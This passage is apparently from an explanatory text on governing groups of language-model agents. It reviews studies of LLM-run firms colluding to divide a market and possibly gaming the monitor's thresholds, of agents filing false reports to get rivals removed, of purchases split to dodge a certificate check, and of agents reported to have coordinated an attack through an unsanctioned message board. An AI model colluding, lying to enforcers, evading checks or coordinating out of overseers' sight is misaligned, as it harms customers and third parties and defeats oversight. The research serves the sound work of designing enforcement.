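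The models therefore recognise simple violations quite well, at least in short stories with a clear offence. These stories do not test whether the models can recognise a harm that arises only from several agents' combined actions, as when three factories dump on the same day. A model that recognises a violation may also still commit it, as the purchasing assistants show.

### Firms that divide a market

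In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied two firms run by language models that sold two products in such a market over many rounds. The firms could not send each other messages, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes from round to round.

The experiment replicates earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which costs and prices give the firms a reason to collude. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. The price of a product is 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the total quantity. The table compares competition with an arrangement in which each firm makes only its cheaper product.

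| | Units of cheaper product | Units of other product | Price of each product | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 47 | 27 | $63 | $1,444 |
| Divided market | 60 | 0 | $70 | $1,800 |

Both firms gain from dividing the market, and their customers pay more. But a firm could earn $2,000 in a round by also making 20 units of the other firm's product, so the arrangement lasts only if neither firm does this.

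Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes:

- Under the "ungoverned" regime, the firms only had to maximise their profit.
- Under the "constitutional" regime, the prompt also prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. It warned the firms that somebody might monitor them, but violations had no consequences.
- Under the "institutional" regime, a program monitored the firms and imposed penalties according to a governance graph.

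A governance graph is a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to a warning, a fine and finally a suspension. After each round, a program that doesn't use a language model checks the public figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. A second program then moves the firm to another state, but only if the graph contains that move.

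A warning carries no fine. The fines are 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for several rounds. Firms can also return to good standing. For example, competing properly for two rounds earns a credit that lowers the fine. At the start of each round, each firm receives a notice of both firms' status and how to recover.

This regime relies mainly on sanctions, since the firms still choose their own quantities. Suspension is its only form of regimentation. In the example above, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 per round. A 35% fine is $630, which equals the gain from nearly two rounds, and a 100% fine equals the gain from about five.

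The researchers measured collusion by how far one firm dominated each product and how far each firm specialised, compared with the competitive outcome. They combined the two measures into a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). They measured dominance as the sum of the firms' squared market shares. In the example, competition gives shares of 64% and 36% and a value of 0.54, while a fully divided market gives 1, which is 86% higher. An increase of more than 80% counts as severe.

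Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three of the pairings, both firms used the same model.

| | Ungoverned | Rules only in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The rules in the prompt had no reliable effect. With them, the average collusion level fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. If the graph made no difference, the chance of all six changing in the same direction would be about 3%.

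But even with the graph, the firms did not obey from the start. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. No run under any regime reached level 0.

The result is also somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the program fines firms for the same signs the researchers use to measure collusion. The firms may have learned to avoid these signs without serving customers any better. For example, if both firms cut their output of both products by a tenth, prices rise but market shares and specialisation stay the same. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might exploit fixed thresholds. Comparing the three regimes also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which told firms to diversify.

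### Agents that report one another

A program could monitor this market because all the quantities were public. Violations such as misleading advertisements are harder to detect, so a designer may want agents to report each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulated environments. In one, marketing agents compete for users' votes on social media; in another, chatbots compete to give the answers users prefer; and in the third, fishing businesses share a lake and can exhaust its stock.

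The prompt states norms for each environment, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and agents may report anyone who breaks them. Half the agents are "good" and half are "bad". Some bad agents use a model that the researchers trained on harmful material unrelated to the task, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. Others have prompts with instructions that range from winning at all costs to misusing the reports.

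The simplest mechanism removes every reported agent, and a removed agent earns nothing more. Bad agents exploited this by filing false reports against competitors. Even the agents trained on unrelated material did so, although nobody had told them to. As a result, the mechanism removed good marketing agents and chatbots nearly as fast as bad ones. Obeying the norms therefore hardly reduced an agent's risk of punishment, and the previous section showed that sanctions can't deter anyone in that situation.

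On the lake, the specially trained agents mostly filed accurate reports, perhaps because overfishing by others also harms them. But when the bad agents were prompted to win at all costs, they filed so many false reports that the system removed most agents within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt tried four improvements:

1. *Checked* has a small language model check each report, and removes the reported agent only if the check confirms a violation. False reporters can simply try again.
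2. *Backfire* also removes the reporter if the check rejects the report. This deters false reports but punishes honest mistakes just as harshly.
3. *RepVote* gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports. It checks an agent only when the reputations behind the reports against it add up to a threshold.
4. *EscRepVote* works like RepVote, but each additional false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the last.

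For an agent with v confirmed and f false reports, the last two mechanisms calculate reputation as

- RepVote: (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)
- EscRepVote: (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how heavily false reports count. Every agent starts at 2/3, which is also the threshold, so a newcomer's first report triggers a check. With k = 3, one false report lowers this to 2/6 under EscRepVote, so two such agents have to report somebody before a check takes place. An agent that has filed ten accurate and ten false reports still has a reputation of 12/23, or 0.52, under RepVote. Under EscRepVote, it has 12/178, or 0.07, and the system practically ignores it.

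Each mechanism's score measures how well it removed agents that broke norms while keeping those that didn't. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across twelve combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 0.74 | 3.14 |
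| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Backfire did best in several settings where prompts encouraged agents to misuse reports, but it did worse than chance with the specially trained chatbots. EscRepVote came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations, so it is the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

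These scores measure whether a mechanism removes the right agents, but not whether the threat of removal makes agents behave better. The mechanisms also rely on language models to check reports, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive the checker. Their measure of who broke a norm also comes from a language model, and it agreed with a more expensive one on 81% to 89% of agents.

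### Conventions that nobody wrote

Language-model agents can also settle on a common rule without a designer. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), using a game similar to the T-shirt game described earlier. Agents meet in random pairs, and each picks a name from a list. They receive a reward if the names match and a penalty if they don't. Over time, the whole group comes to use the same name.

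Agents' existing preferences can influence which name a group chooses. When agents built on Llama 3 could choose from the 26 letters of the alphabet, those with no memory of earlier rounds already favoured "A", and the groups then settled on "A".

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the known result. They add that the rules favour agreement, because agents drop all other names after a match. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this concern does not rule out genuine group dynamics, and that these dynamics also vary between models.

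Who is right may not matter much to a designer, because in both cases the agents coordinate without instructions. This can do harm when agents ought to act differently. If the three factories all use a model that favours day 1 as strongly as Llama 3 favours "A", they will all dump on that day. Using different models may not prevent harmful coordination. In the Cournot market, firms using different models colluded about as much as firms using the same one.

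### Which guarantees carry over?

A ban that the environment enforces works for language models as it does for any other program. If the purchasing software accepts only certified suppliers, the assistant can't buy from others, however it interprets the regulation. But as with the trains in the tunnel, this guarantee depends on how accurately the designer has modeled the available actions. If the software checks certificates only for orders over $1,000, an assistant could split a $2,800 purchase into three smaller orders and buy from the cheapest supplier, even an uncertified one. Such gaps are probably harder to rule out for agents that can write code, use many tools and talk to each other.

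Guarantees that depend on agents obeying the laws do not carry over to agents built on language models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

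The guarantees of useful laws, of safe actions under gap-free laws, and of laws that let each agent plan as if it were alone all depend on agents obeying the law. Redundant bans help if only a few agents disobey, but agents built on the same model may all misread a rule in the same way.

When agents disobey a useful law, the law still helps to identify the offender if it bans specific actions and someone has recorded what each agent did. A rule against "dividing the market" is much harder to apply, because competing firms also produce more of what they can make cheaply, which can look like dividing the market.

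Guarantees based on incentives hold only partly for agents built on language models. Fines reduced collusion in the Cournot market, but the purchasing assistants responded to the wording of a rule as well as to the size of the fine. A designer therefore has to test how a particular model responds instead of deducing its response from the payoffs.

Designers can still prove properties of the program that enforces the law. A governance graph has only a few states, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose using model checking to look for loopholes in it, such as cycles that cost a firm nothing. For example, a firm might divide the market until it receives a warning, compete until the warning expires and then start again. A model checker could show whether the graph allows this, but not how often a language model would do it.
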